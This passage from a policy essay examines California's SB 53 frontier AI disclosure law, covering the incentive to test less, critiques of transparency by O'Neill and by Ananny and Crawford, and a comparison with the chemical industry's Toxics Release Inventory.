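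A harder objection concerns incentives. California requires a large developer to summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A company can't be sure what a new test will show.
2. If it runs the test and finds a serious problem, it has to publish at least a summary, which may delay the release, frighten customers and attract lawsuits.
3. If it doesn't run the test, it has no result to publish and makes no false statement by saying nothing.
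4. The company may therefore do better by testing less, even when everyone else would be safer if it tested more.

In a hypothetical case, a company sees a 20% chance that a new biology test will reveal a serious weakness. Publishing the weakness would cost it $50 million, while publishing a clean result would earn it $5 million in goodwill. The expected value of testing, in millions of dollars, is 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 5 = −6, so the company skips the test. But finding a weakness early lets the company fix it. If that would save $40 million in later losses, the expected value rises to 0.2 × (−50 + 40) + 0.8 × 5 = +2, and the test is worth running.

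Whether the argument holds therefore depends on how much of the later harm the company expects to pay for. It might pay for most of the harm from an ordinary product fault. In a catastrophe, the victims would bear most of the loss, and the company might not survive to compensate them.

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analyzed a general version of this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, a firm that is allowed to stay silent about the risks it finds has more reason to look for them, so mandatory disclosure can leave the public knowing less.

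SB 53 partly guards against this, because a developer has to run any test it promises in its framework. But the developer writes the framework, so the incentive to test less can become an incentive to promise fewer tests. It is unclear how strong this effect is. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published findings that embarrassed them, and nobody appears to have measured whether developers test less now than before the law. If they do, the remedy is to require certain tests, or at least to make each developer list the standard tests it did not run.

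Candid developers can also suffer for what they disclose, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, but a weaker one against requiring every large developer to disclose, since competitors that kept quiet would then have to disclose too.

### Information without understanding or power

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned whether openness builds trust. British institutions had spent years becoming more open, but she saw little sign that people trusted them more. She argued that openness can release a "flood of unsorted information and misinformation" that only confuses people unless they can sort and assess it. It can also make information less candid. An employer who knows that a reference will become public may write something bland, and an official may leave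 out whatever is awkward. O'Neill thought that restoring trust required reducing deception and worrying less about secrecy. In her view, people place trust well when they can question a source and check what it tells them.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford applied similar doubts to computer systems in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), which sets out ten limits of transparency. Several fit frontier AI closely. Disclosure achieves little if the company can ignore how people respond. A company can hide an important fact among thousands of trivial ones. A system may change soon after someone describes it, and even its builders may not fully understand it. Ananny and Crawford also argue that looking inside a system is the wrong way to hold it accountable, because its effects depend on the people and institutions around it.

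The resident encountered most of these problems in the system card for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's promise to keep risk at "acceptable" levels is much like O'Neill's bland reference.

The reply is that groups such as the Midas Project and METR can do some of this work for her. The working group also seems to have anticipated part of O'Neill's criticism, since it asked for information that is "legible" and "verifiable" as well as available. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. No regulator would have to approve them, but scientists could point out mistakes.

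This reply is a better answer to the worry about understanding than to the worry about power. A scientist who finds a mistake in a safety case still needs the company to correct it. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's published promises helped the state make its case, but older laws allowed the state to bring that case to court.

### A test from the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1985 there was a smaller leak at one of the company's plants in West Virginia. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which created the Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory required factories above a certain size to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they had released into the air, water and ground or sent elsewhere, but it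 did not itself limit those releases. The list began with about 300 chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the reports in a public database, and the first figures, for 1987, came out in 1989.

Journalists and environmental groups used the figures to rank the worst polluters, nationally and town by town. The economist James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Some executives acted before the public had seen the data. In 1988, Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90%. Members of Congress cited the figures when they strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990. California's working group hopes AI disclosure will lead to a roughly similar result.

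Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s. It is less certain how much of this drop was real and how much the inventory caused. Factories reported their own figures, and the law let them estimate. Some of the reductions came from new ways of estimating or classifying waste. Other environmental laws were also getting stricter. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the readings. Their statistical tests also raised doubts about the figures for lead and nitric acid. A pound of one chemical can also be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so a factory could report a lower total and still put its neighbours at greater risk.

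Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied the inventory and other disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They describe an effective policy as a cycle in which people receive information in a form they can use in decisions they already make, and change what they do. The organization that disclosed the information then notices and changes its own behaviour. If any step fails, the policy achieves little. Frontier AI disclosure lacks several of the features that helped the inventory complete this cycle.

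| Feature | Toxics Release Inventory | California's frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Standard units | Pounds of each listed chemical | None; each developer chooses its own tests and scales |
| Comparability | The same form every year, in one public database | Separate documents in different formats |
| Local users | People who live near a known factory | No particular neighbourhood, since a model's risks can fall on anyone |
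| Missing measurements | The factory must give a reasonable estimate | The developer summarizes the assessments it carried out |
| Secrecy | A factory can hide a chemical's identity but must justify this to the EPA, and anyone can ask the agency to release it | The developer decides what to redact |
| Lawsuits | Citizens can sue over a missing report, though since 1998 not if the factory has already filed it late | Only the attorney general can sue for penalties |

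The inventory complicates the argument about minimum standards. Companies appear to have changed their behaviour although it gave them no safety standard to meet, but Congress did tell them exactly what to count and how to report it. SB 53 sets neither a safety standard nor a measurement standard, and the measurement standard may be easier to add. In comments on the working group's draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) pointed out that companies use different technical methods to assess the same capability, so researchers struggle to compare them. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls for public, standardized tests to close what he calls a "verification asymmetry", meaning that AI systems are improving faster than anyone's ability to check them. Taylor runs an AI company, but he also set up the US government's centre for AI standards.

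The chemical law also offers an answer to the incentive argument. A factory that had never measured its emissions still had to report an estimate, so it couldn't avoid disclosure by choosing not to measure. A comparable AI law would list the main dangers and require every developer to give its best estimate for each, explain its method, and state which tests it had skipped. The estimates might be poor, as some of the factories' were, but outsiders could see where and compare them with other companies'.

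The comparison with the inventory has limits. A pound of lead is the same measure every year, but a biology test that was difficult one year may be too easy for the next model, and publishing the questions can spoil it. A common test would need regular replacement, which would make it harder to follow a company over time. Incident counts are probably the closest AI equivalent to pounds, provided that every company uses the same definition. Even then, AI disclosure would lack the inventory's local users, because a model has no neighbours in the way a chemical plant does. A family living beside a plant knows which company to complain to and may be able to embarrass its manager at a town meeting.

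### Objections outside the laws' subject

Disclosures about catastrophic risks, however complete, would be of little use to someone whose objection is about something else. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* notes how heavily SB 53 concentrates on extreme dangers, such as a model that evades its developer's control. The working group deliberately left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres, and described them as subjects for further work. In its report, the group did ask for more openness about how people use models across the economy, the area where it found companies least transparent, but SB 53 doesn't require that information.

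Suppose the resident's brother is a bookkeeper who thinks companies shouldn't build systems to replace people like him. This is a purpose objection, and better safeguards against biological weapons won't answer it. He would want to know how many businesses use a model for bookkeeping and whether they have cut staff, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose either. A neighbour who objects to AI's electricity use has a similar problem. The European Union requires developers to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption in technical documentation, which the AI Office can request but the public can't.

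California's SB 53 also does a little, beyond disclosure, for people who worry about a few companies gaining too much power. It includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give academics and startups free or cheap access, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The cluster might help a few more people build AI, but outsiders wouldn't learn from it how the largest developers use their influence.

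Legislators can reasonably say that no single law has to cover everything, and a narrow law is easier to pass and enforce. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't do it alone. On that view, the bookkeeper should look to employers and the agencies that regulate them, since a developer may not know which jobs its customers have cut. But he may also object to the developer's decision to build and sell the system, and to contest that decision he would need to know how the company expects the system to affect jobs like his.
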